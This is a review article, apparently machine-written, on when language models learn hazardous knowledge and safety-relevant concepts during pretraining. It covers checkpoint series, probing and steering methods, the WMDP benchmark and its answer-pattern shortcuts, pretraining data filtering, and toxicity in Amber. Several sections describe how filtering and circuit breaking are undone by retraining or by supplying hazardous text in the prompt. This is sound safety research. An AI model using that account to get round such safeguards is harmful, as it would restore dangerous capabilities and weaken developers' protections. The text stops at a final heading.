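# When Language Models Acquire Harmful Knowledge and Safety-Relevant Concepts During Pretraining

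## Checkpoint series and the tools used to read them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), millions or billions of numbers that start at random values. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps until the predictions fit a very large body of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. A checkpoint series is the set of checkpoints from one training run, in order.

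Developers save checkpoints mainly so they can recover if hardware fails during a training run, which lasts weeks or months. Most publish only the last one. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, objected that outside researchers must then either study the final model, which reveals little about its development, or pay for a new run. A finished model's weights reflect the combined effect of all its training text but don't record the order in which it learned things, so two models can give the same answer even if one learned it in the first week and the other in the last.

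A developer can make a model safer by removing text before training, adding safety material partway through, or tuning the model at the end. The best choice depends partly on when the model acquires hazardous knowledge and the concepts needed to handle it. The ordinary training log tracks loss, a measure of prediction error, which falls almost steadily and so doesn't show when this happens. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, estimated how many dimensions a model's internal activity effectively occupied at successive checkpoints. That number collapsed, then grew, then shrank again, while the loss went down.

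### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the training text. The model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code, academic papers and similar material. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, is a short second stage on selected, higher-quality text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass some test, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

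*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and another 50 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training of the Olmo 3 family added about 45 billion. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 97 percent of the total.

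The training stages overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix, so a "base" model may already have seen a lot of assistant-like text. Midtraining also changes both the data and the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment). In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) switched to better data while reducing the learning rate to zero.

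A jump at this point is hard to interpret. *How2Everything* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of how-to procedures mined from the web, reports that the 7B OLMo-2 model scored 10.43 at the end of pretraining and 22.29 after midtraining. The gain could come from new knowledge, the lower learning rate, or practice at following instructions. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model family, made the same two changes late in their run but saw no large benchmark gain in the larger of their two models. They suspect its learning rate was too low.

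### The public series

Most of the public research uses five checkpoint series. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built one of them, *Pythia*, at EleutherAI, an open research group, to study how models change during training. They trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare sizes at the same point in training, and they saved ten extra checkpoints within the first 512 steps. The intermediate checkpoints let them date a change that they could not have dated from the final weights alone. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task began to track how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text only after step 65,000, about 45 percent of the way through training.

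Amber, from the LLM360 project, is a single model. Liu and colleagues split its training text into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint after each. The even spacing is convenient, but the first chunk is 3.5 billion tokens long, so no checkpoint captures changes before that point.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, produced both OLMo-2 and Olmo 3. The original 1B run of OLMo-2 has few checkpoints from early in training. Ai2 later repeated the early part of the run and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. According to the model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the repeat began from the same initial weights but is not identical to the original run, because large training runs are not exactly repeatable. For the finished 7B model, Walsh and colleagues ran midtraining three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting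 weights, so no single run ever had the final model's weights.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the longest runs of the five, on text from more than 1,800 languages. They filtered toxic material out of the pretraining text and altered the training objective to discourage word-for-word memorisation. Both choices could change when the models acquire harmful knowledge and safety-relevant concepts.

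| Series | Model sizes | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Developers' report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model; every 2.1 billion tokens, denser at the start | Biderman and colleagues |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26 trillion | 360; every 3.5 billion tokens | Liu and colleagues |
| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.0, 3.9, 5.0 and 6.1 trillion | Thousands across the family; every 2.1 billion tokens in the repeated 1B opening | Walsh and colleagues |
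| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.93 and 5.5 trillion | All intermediate checkpoints; some 7B ones only 4.2 billion tokens apart | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15 trillion | Intermediate checkpoints for both sizes | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |

Newer checkpoint series are slow to arrive. According to the undated model card for *Apertus v1.5 8B*, a successor that also handles images and audio, intermediate checkpoints will be released "in the coming weeks". *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) still relied on Pythia, OLMo-2, Olmo 3 and the much older GPT-2.

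### Converting steps into tokens

Studies often give dates in steps. One step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed one batch of text, and batches differ in size from run to run. The 1B OLMo-2 model takes 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time:

512 × 4,096 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

Step 1,000 therefore falls at about 2.1 billion tokens, and step 36,000 at 75.5 billion, usually rounded to 76 billion. The 7B model of the same family uses batches twice as large, so its step 1,000 comes after 4.2 billion tokens. No single steps-to-tokens rate works for Apertus, because its developers doubled the batch size during training, after 8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 4.4 trillion for the larger.

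Run lengths need the same care, because published figures differ. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, puts pretraining of the 7B Olmo 3 at about 10 trillion tokens and the finished 1B OLMo-2 at about 2.2 trillion. Olmo 3's developers, Ettinger and colleagues, report a total of 5.93 trillion, which is consistent with their batch size of about 4 million tokens and the final pretraining step of 1,413,814. A total of 10 trillion would require about 7 million tokens per step. For the 1B OLMo-2, the code repository for Ai2's *OLMo* labels the last pretraining checkpoint with 4,001 billion tokens. The error matters most when researchers date an event as a share of the run, because one percent of Olmo 3's pretraining is 59 billion tokens by the developers' figure and 100 billion by Reblitz-Richardson's.

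### Knowing, representing and being easy to change

People who ask when a model "learns about" something harmful may mean any of three things. They may mean whether the model can answer a particular factual question correctly. They may mean whether it represents a concept, so that its internal activity differs in a regular way between, say, threatening and friendly text. Or they may mean how readily later tuning can change its behavior.

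A model can have a general concept of danger without knowing specific dangerous facts, or the reverse. For example, it can distinguish threats from greetings but know no dangerous chemistry. Testing for either one doesn't show how much tuning the model would need before it declined a harmful request, or how long the effect of that tuning would last.

### Four instruments and one example

Suppose a model trains on text that includes field guides to mushrooms, and one species in the guides, the grey lantern, is deadly. A researcher has the whole checkpoint series and wants to know when the model learned about poisonous mushrooms.

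To get a benchmark score, the researcher writes 100 questions with four options each, such as which of four species is safe to eat. Guessing earns about 25. An early checkpoint scores 27 and the last one 70, so the model became able to pick out right answers somewhere in between. A high score is fairly good evidence of knowledge, provided the questions themselves were not in the training text.

A low score is weaker evidence of ignorance, because the early model may link the grey lantern with death and still be unable to handle lettered options. Walsh and colleagues note that small base models need a different format, in which the evaluator scores each possible answer separately. Because their small test models could score at chance on multiple-choice questions, Ettinger and colleagues instead measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Scores can also fall during training.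 Amber's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell before it rose, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, declined as training went on.

To train a **linear probe**, the researcher collects 200 sentences, half about poisonous mushrooms and half about edible ones, and runs them through a checkpoint. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each sentence. The researcher trains a simple classifier on one layer's activations from 160 sentences and tests it on the other 40. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for each of Amber's 32 layers at all 360 checkpoints, training 11,520 classifiers for every property they studied.

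Some studies report accuracy and others report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random sentence labeled poisonous a higher score than a random one labeled edible. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0.9, the probe ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information. That information may be shallower than the researcher hoped. If every sentence about something poisonous contains the word "deadly", for example, the probe only needs to detect that word. Probes can succeed even on untrained models, and their accuracy often reaches its maximum so early in training that it barely changes afterward.

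A classifier can also read a property from a model without the model's later layers using that information. Reblitz-Richardson looked for a mismatch between the two in the 7B Olmo 3 and found that moral content was easiest to read in one part of the network but had the most influence on the output in another. He presents this only as an exploratory observation, because the place where moral content was easiest to read shifted with the probe's random seed and the influence test lacked a control.

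**Direction and cosine similarity.** Instead of training a classifier, the researcher can average the activations for each group of sentences and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, an arrow pointing from "edible" towards "poisonous". With only two activations per sentence, the sums fit on a napkin. If an early checkpoint has averages of (2, 3) for poisonous and (1, 1) for edible, its direction is (1, 2). If the last checkpoint has (5, 1) and (1, 1), its direction is (4, 0). Cosine similarity compares the two arrows and ignores their lengths:

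(1×4 + 2×0) / (√5 × 4) ≈ 0.45

A value of 1 would mean that the two directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. So the concept's direction has changed considerably since the early checkpoint, but it still partly matches the earlier one.

The same similarity is more significant in a real model. The 7B models have 4,096 activations per layer, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. But real activations are concentrated in fewer dimensions, and Li and colleagues found that this concentration changes during training. A researcher therefore needs to measure a baseline, for instance the similarity of directions built from sentences with shuffled labels. Cosine similarity also measures only geometry, and a direction can turn a long way while still having much the same effect on the model's output.

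**Steering** tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, which a probe cannot establish. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer while the model writes. Qian and colleagues write this as *h′ = h + αv*, where *h* is the original activation, *v* the direction and *α* the steering strength. If the imaginary model starts warning of liver failure when asked to describe an ordinary field mushroom, the direction has influenced its behaviour.

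Steering strength must be chosen carefully because activations change in overall size during pretraining, so a push that is gentle at one checkpoint may overwhelm the model at another. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) therefore set the push to a fraction of the steered model's average activation size. They also tried random and shuffled directions to check that the effect did not come from just any disturbance. Too strong a push ruins the text. Qian and colleagues found that the share of toxic output kept falling as they steered harder, but the model began to produce repetition and gibberish, which a toxicity classifier may well classify as harmless.

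Even a clean steering result shows only that the model responds to the direction when someone adds it, not that the model relies on it otherwise. When researchers build the direction from the model's own writing, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do, the method can't work until the model writes coherently. The model may have learned the concept at an earlier checkpoint.

Researchers need an experiment, rather than any of the four instruments, to answer the question about later tuning. In an early example, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7 and 21 percent of Pythia runs on text in which they had made most pronouns feminine, which lowered the measured gender bias. A safety researcher can likewise give several checkpoints the same tuning and compare the results. But differences in the results may have causes other than what each checkpoint had learned about harm. A later checkpoint has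 seen more text and is more capable in general, and one from the middle of a run comes from a period of large weight adjustments, before the final reduction in learning rate.

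## How hazardous knowledge is learned, and what removing its sources shows

Ordinary facts are a good starting point because researchers can insert harmless ones into a training run and count the exposures. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with the first generation of OLMo models in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, so that the facts could not have appeared in earlier training data. They resumed training on the original data from early, middle and late checkpoints, at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and replaced part of a batch with the invented passages every 100 steps. One version of the experiment presented each passage ten times in identical form, another presented ten paraphrases of it, and a third presented it once.

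After each step, they measured the log probability that the model gave to the right ending of a test sentence. Some test sentences came word for word from a passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several statements from the passage.

The probability of the right ending jumped soon after each exposure and then sank as training moved on to other text. Part of each gain remained until the next exposure, so the gains added up. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined statements.

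To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each mention of the deadly grey lantern mushroom raises the log probability of the right answer by 0.5, and the model loses 0.3 of that before the next mention. The net gain is 0.2 per mention, so after 20 mentions the log probability has risen by 4, which makes the right answer about 55 times as likely. If the mentions are so far apart that the model loses the whole 0.5 each time, it makes no progress however long training lasts.

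Chang and colleagues fitted the forgetting with a simple formula. If *R* is the share of the gain that remains, then between step *t₁* and step *t₂* after the last exposure

ΔR ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The model therefore loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The paper calls this a power law, though the formula is logarithmic. The constant *a* was mostly higher for identical passages than for paraphrases. Repeating identical passages gave a bigger boost at first, but by the end of the experiment paraphrases had produced about the same gain.

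Extrapolating from the forgetting curves, they hypothesized a "learnability threshold": a fact that appears too rarely never becomes probable enough for the model to produce it. They expect the threshold to vary with the kind of fact.

### Whether the stage of training matters

The gain per exposure was no larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. The exception was the early 1B checkpoint, which learned erratically, so a small model may need a certain amount of training before it can learn facts reliably. The gain was larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model. Models seemed to forget repeated passages more slowly at the late checkpoint, but that difference disappeared when Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate.

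Another study from the same year found that learning gets harder. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked at the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. Each such layer can be treated as a store of "memory vectors", which it mixes in different amounts for each token. If *pᵢ* is the average share of vector *i* in the mix, the layer's entropy is

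H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's "knowledge entropy" is the sum over its layers. A layer that drew equally on four vectors would have an entropy of about 1.39. One that drew 97 percent of its mix from a single vector and 1 percent from each of the others would have about 0.17.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily through pretraining in both the 1B and 7B OLMo models. Kim and colleagues trained checkpoints from different stages on biomedical abstracts mixed with passages from the same invented-facts dataset. Later checkpoints learned fewer of the new facts and forgot more of what they had already learned. When the researchers made the neglected vectors more active, learning and retention both improved, though not to the level of an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy. This supports their explanation but suggests it is incomplete.

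Differences in design could explain the disagreement. Chang and colleagues continued the original pretraining and measured the jump right after each exposure. Kim and colleagues switched to a new subject, used batches one-sixteenth the size in their main runs, and measured what the model had kept at the end. Chang and colleagues had also found that smaller batches speed up forgetting. Kim and colleagues' entropy result is therefore more informative about adapting an existing model to a new field, while Chang and colleagues' experiment is more informative about pretraining itself.

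Both studies used models that Ai2 has since replaced. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) returned to the question of how much exposure a model needs to learn a fact, this time retraining the 1B OLMo-2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. They had another model paraphrase four of the invented texts 10,000 times each. Every 1,000 steps, a control program measured the probability the model assigned to the right answers. The program inserted more paraphrases into the next stretch of training if the probability was below target and fewer if it was above. The target rose linearly from 0 to 0.08.

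The model finished at 0.05 and answered 25 percent of the relevant questions correctly without being given answer options. The program had inserted 26 million tokens, about 0.012 percent of the training text, or 0.003 percent for each of the four texts. Bordt and Pawelczyk offer 0.003 percent as a rough estimate of the dose a model needs to learn a text robustly, but "robustly" overstates an accuracy of 25 percent. They also caution that the dose kept changing and that machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural text. The experiment can't show when a model would learn a fact without intervention, because the program controlled the pace of learning.

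In other tests from the same run, the effect of benchmark questions inserted early in training had largely faded by the end, although questions repeated 144 times still gave the model a measurable advantage. Text the researchers had marked with random noise was easier to detect in the model if it came late in training. Late text therefore affects the final model more than early text does, though repeating early text many times can partly offset the difference.

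### What WMDP measures

To study hazardous facts, researchers need a test that is safe to publish. Most use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built it with academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000. Its four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of what an attacker would need. The developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. An early version of the paper reports 4,157 questions, but later work uses fewer. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, for a total of 3,668.

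According to the WMDP paper, a model that scores low on the benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon requires.

High scores are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model can evidently answer many of the biology questions by recognising what a correct answer tends to look like. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part, where guessing would score 25. They also showed three language models the four options without the question, and the models scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the biology set.

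O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter sets. The first contains the 868 questions left after removing those 405. The second has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the answer options together. The evaluator scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare them.

The cybersecurity part has a different weakness. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled questions did not test dangerous knowledge. A model with all its hazardous knowledge removed could still answer those questions.

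On WMDP, as on any multiple-choice test, a low score at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model tracked in English and Italian, describes MMLU accuracy close to chance at early checkpoints, even though the model's predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving.

No published study appears to have tracked WMDP, or a similar hazardous-knowledge score, across a public checkpoint series. The timing has to be inferred from how models learn ordinary facts, and that evidence supports only part of the inference. Models probably accumulate hazardous facts gradually, as they do ordinary ones, since the training procedure treats both the same way. If so, a model does not become knowledgeable about dangerous biology at any single moment. It should learn facts earlier when many documents repeat them in different words,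 and late or never when only a handful of specialist papers contain them. A midtraining stage rich in scientific papers could contribute more of this knowledge than its length suggests.

The experiments with invented facts cannot show when in pretraining a model learns a real fact or how many exposures it needs. An invented fact about a government of Mars has no connection to the rest of the training text, whereas a fact about a virus is surrounded by textbook biology that may make it easier to learn or guess. The experiments also measured the probability a model assigned to a short phrase, not its ability to use the fact in a laboratory.

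### Removing the sources

Another way to find out where knowledge comes from is to remove the likely sources and train the model again. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this for the biology part of WMDP. They trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models with Pythia's architecture, each on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Half of the midtraining text was more web pages, and the rest was mainly academic writing and instruction data. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on WMDP for a drop to be visible.

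The filter worked in up to two steps. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flagged any document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. The researchers tried two main versions:

- The strong filter used the blocklist alone and discarded everything it flagged. This removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of midtraining documents, or roughly 35 million and 8 million documents.
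- The weak filter was identical in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents. Flagged documents that the classifier had approved took their place, which kept the amount of science in the mix about the same.

The filtered models trained twice on a small part of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Running both steps on all of the data would increase the computation required by less than 1 percent.

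The blocklist was deliberately crude. In tests, it caught about 98 percent of its target documents, but on a mix that included web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were targets. Much of what the strong filter removed was therefore ordinary science.

On the full WMDP biology set, the unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent, the strongly filtered model 39.9 and the weakly filtered model 41.2. The unfiltered score is only about seven points above what the longest-answer rule achieves, so the stricter sets are more informative. Besides the two main versions, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with the remaining combinations of filters:

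| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | 868 harder questions | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
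| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

With the options hidden, every filtered model scored about as well as guessing. On the 868 harder questions, they lost six to nine points but stayed well above 25 percent. The models may have kept some of the knowledge, or the harder questions may still contain clues. Their average score on four standard benchmarks of general knowledge hardly changed.

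O'Brien and colleagues checked whether filtering had only made the models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on the format, and both improved by about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The researchers also added documents with false biology to midtraining, expecting them to lower the test score further. The score often rose instead, which suggests that a higher score doesn't always reflect more accurate knowledge. They suspect that biology-like text, even when it was wrong, helped the models spot plausible answers.

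Both the filter's blocklist and its classifier came from papers that the WMDP developers had collected, including some that were sources of the test questions. Filtering might work less well for a danger that nobody had catalogued so thoroughly.

### Filtering by stage

The table can't show which stage of training matters more. Every filtered model had some filter in both stages, so those rows compare only strong filters with weak ones. The differences between them are also small, and each row is a single model. With 868 questions, a score near 35 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone.

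The missing comparison is between a model filtered only in pretraining and one filtered only in midtraining, each trained to the end. It would show whether a model can learn from 50 billion tokens of science-heavy midtraining text what it missed in 500 billion tokens of filtered pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models from the end of pretraining, both unfiltered and filtered at three strengths, so another group could add the midtraining stage. They also released intermediate checkpoints for most of their models. Scoring those checkpoints would provide the curve over training that nobody has yet published, with a filtered run for comparison.

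### Retraining, and information in the prompt

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a safeguard for such a model has to survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on papers about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Before retraining, the methods performed roughly equally, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly ahead when the options were hidden. During retraining, filtering stayed effective more than ten times as long as the post-training methods. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

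This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since a model that was only hiding it should have recovered it quickly. It is weaker evidence of lasting safety, because the researchers say that 300 million tokens is not very much and that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect that finding good text on the subject would be the harder part for an attacker.

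Filtering did not stop models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question, because they could still read and reason in general. Circuit breaking did impair their ability to use supplied information, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied text together. A company that offers a model only through its own interface could take advantage of this weakness by connecting the model to a library of hazardous information for trusted users only.

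### Later tests of filtering

No other group in the work discussed here has repeated O'Brien's WMDP experiment at the same size, but others have tested filtering with ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model with about 1/30 of the computing, and as well as the model trained with the finer method with less than 1/7,000. Both effects grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters, which is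 still small by current standards.

Rathi and Radford also found that a model can recognise a subject it has little knowledge of. Linear probes separated medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, even though the largest filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. The same probes did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so the filtered models had kept the broad category but lost much of the detail within it.

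*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to filtering by periodically training models to predict medical text worse during pretraining on filtered text. The resulting model with about 1 billion parameters needed 20 times as much retraining as a filtered-only model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Starting suppression 60 percent of the way through pretraining gave more resistance to retraining than starting at the beginning, but in the 521-million-parameter model an early start kept about 85 percent of that resistance and did less damage to general and biological knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model must represent medicine separately from neighbouring subjects before suppression can target it, and that larger models reach this point sooner.

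In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the model with filtering alone caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, compared with 300 million tokens in the WMDP experiment. The different measures of recovery probably explain most of this gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers in general, which can improve as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, while WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. Estimates of how much harder filtering makes a model to retrain therefore depend heavily on what counts as recovery.

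### Which harms filtering suits

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, and a model that never reads those documents can't easily reconstruct them. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no special information. Filtering has worked less well on such tendencies, and some researchers argue for keeping toxic text because a model may need to recognise it. The hypothesis fits the results so far, but it doesn't settle mixed cases such as text about AI systems, which could affect both what a model knows and how it behaves.

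Filtering out hazardous facts has support beyond the laboratory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related text among its priorities for biological and chemical security. But *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse alignment methods, raises the political objection that the same filters can suppress any information that someone in power dislikes. Because developers reuse public datasets, filtering one of them can also affect models whose makers don't know it was filtered.

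Rathi and Radford tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can still recognize when to decline questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Their explanation is that the first model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That cue is missing for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of words the model has seen in harmless sentences.

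## Toxicity in the Amber checkpoints and in models trained on toxic text

Toxic text (hateful, insulting or abusive language) was one of the first kinds of harmful material that researchers traced through a whole checkpoint series. Qian and colleagues did this in a study published in August 2024, when researchers doing similar work almost entirely studied finished models. They trained linear probes on all 360 Amber checkpoints for five properties they grouped under "trustworthiness".

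| Property | Source of the sentences | What the probe had to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA | True and false answers to 817 questions |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | Toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus examples written by GPT-4 | Uses of personal information that do and do not violate privacy |
| Fairness | StereoSet | Stereotyped statements and others |
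| Robustness | SST-2, a set of film-review sentences | Normal sentences and copies with randomly switched capital letters |

Each probe read the activations at the last token of a sentence. The two classes were about equal in size, so guessing would be right half the time.

Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated for the rest of the run. The paper reports the accuracies only in graphs and doesn't define a threshold for onset. Its main graph covers the first 80 checkpoints, which suggests that most of the rise took place within 280 billion tokens, or 22 percent of training. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. Qian and colleagues found the same pattern in the first 60 checkpoints of the original 7B OLMo.

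The labels overstate what the probes measured. For example, a probe that detects odd capital letters does not show that a model is robust to them. The toxicity test is better because ToxiGen consists largely of implicit insults, which a probe can't identify from swear words. But the study did not compare its probes with a classifier that uses only the words of each sentence, so some of the early rise may reflect the model learning vocabulary.

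### Steering a finished model with an older direction

Qian and colleagues also took directions from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining, at about 630 billion tokens. They used them to steer AmberChat, an assistant that Amber's developers made from the finished base model.

Steering with the truthfulness direction raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that an automated judge rated true from 39 to 73 percent. A direction computed from AmberChat itself raised it to 70 percent. The older direction still worked after the second half of pretraining and fine-tuning, so the model's representation of truthfulness had probably not changed completely. For toxicity, mild steering roughly halved the share of toxic output with almost no loss of fluency.

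Steering for truthfulness also affected other properties. Toxic output fell from 9.2 to 3.6 percent and privacy accuracy rose from 51 to 62 percent, but fairness accuracy fell from 54 to 50 percent and robustness accuracy from 58 to 52 percent. Steering for fairness raised fairness accuracy to 58 percent but lowered a combined score for true and informative answers from 37 to 29 percent. Qian and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning, which did worse on truthfulness. They did not compare it with random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of each change came from the concept and how much from disturbing the model.

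Without steering, AmberChat scored 51 percent on the two-way privacy questions and 54 percent on the fairness questions, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The probes, which are simple classifiers, had extracted the same distinctions from Amber's activations, so AmberChat seems to have made little use of that information.

The researchers tried to close this gap with proxy tuning. At each token, they measured how AmberChat's predictions differed from those of the last Amber checkpoint, then applied that difference to the predictions of an earlier checkpoint. Some of the combined systems did better than AmberChat on TruthfulQA. The earlier checkpoints may have contained useful information that their own answers did not show, although AmberChat's contribution could explain part of the improvement.

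Checkpoints with higher probe accuracy also had better steering results. This fits the idea that clearer representations are easier to control, but later checkpoints had also had more training overall.

### Fitting and compression

The study's most ambitious claim concerns mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here *H(Y)* is the initial uncertainty about *Y*, and *H(Y | X)* is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. If half the sentences in a set are toxic, the uncertainty about whether each one is toxic is 1 bit. Activations that identify every toxic sentence provide the whole bit. Activations that allow 90% accurate guesses leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so they provide 0.53 bits.

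Qian and colleagues tracked how much information each layer's activations shared with the input sentence and with its label, such as "toxic" or "benign". They used the first layer's activations as a stand-in for the sentence. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described two phases in the training of neural networks. A network first gains information about both the input and the label (fitting), then discards details of the input while keeping the information that predicts the label (compression).

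In the released Amber checkpoints, information about the input only declined. The researchers suspected that they had missed an earlier rise, so they repeated the first stretch of pretraining from random weights and saved checkpoints more often. This time, information about the input and information about the label both rose at first. Over the much longer second phase, information about the input fell while information about the label generally kept rising.

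The evidence for fitting therefore comes from one repeat of the first 3.5 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the run. For toxicity, the information about the label also fluctuated, and the researchers attribute this to unstable pretraining.

Another problem is that they did not measure mutual information directly, because it is very hard to compute for thousands of activations at once. They instead used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is zero when two variables are unrelated. HSIC depends on how far apart activations are relative to a width the researcher chooses, so a change in the activations' overall size could lower it even if a layer had discarded no information.

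Later work supports the idea that training has phases, though with complications. Li and colleagues suggest in their geometry study that the expansion and compression they observed may recur late in the 7B OLMo-2 run. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger models first gained information about their outputs and then compressed information about their inputs, as the theory predicts. A smaller model completed the first phase but did not approach the best possible compression. Both studies examined representations of text in general, so neither shows a separate phase in which models learn about toxicity.

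The Amber study is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that researchers could follow safety-relevant concepts through a public checkpoint series, but it could not show how toxic training text had affected the model. Amber's developers, Liu and colleagues, had trained a single model on three existing datasets, combined without further filtering. Finding out what toxic text contributes required training models on different amounts of it.

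### Adding toxic text on purpose

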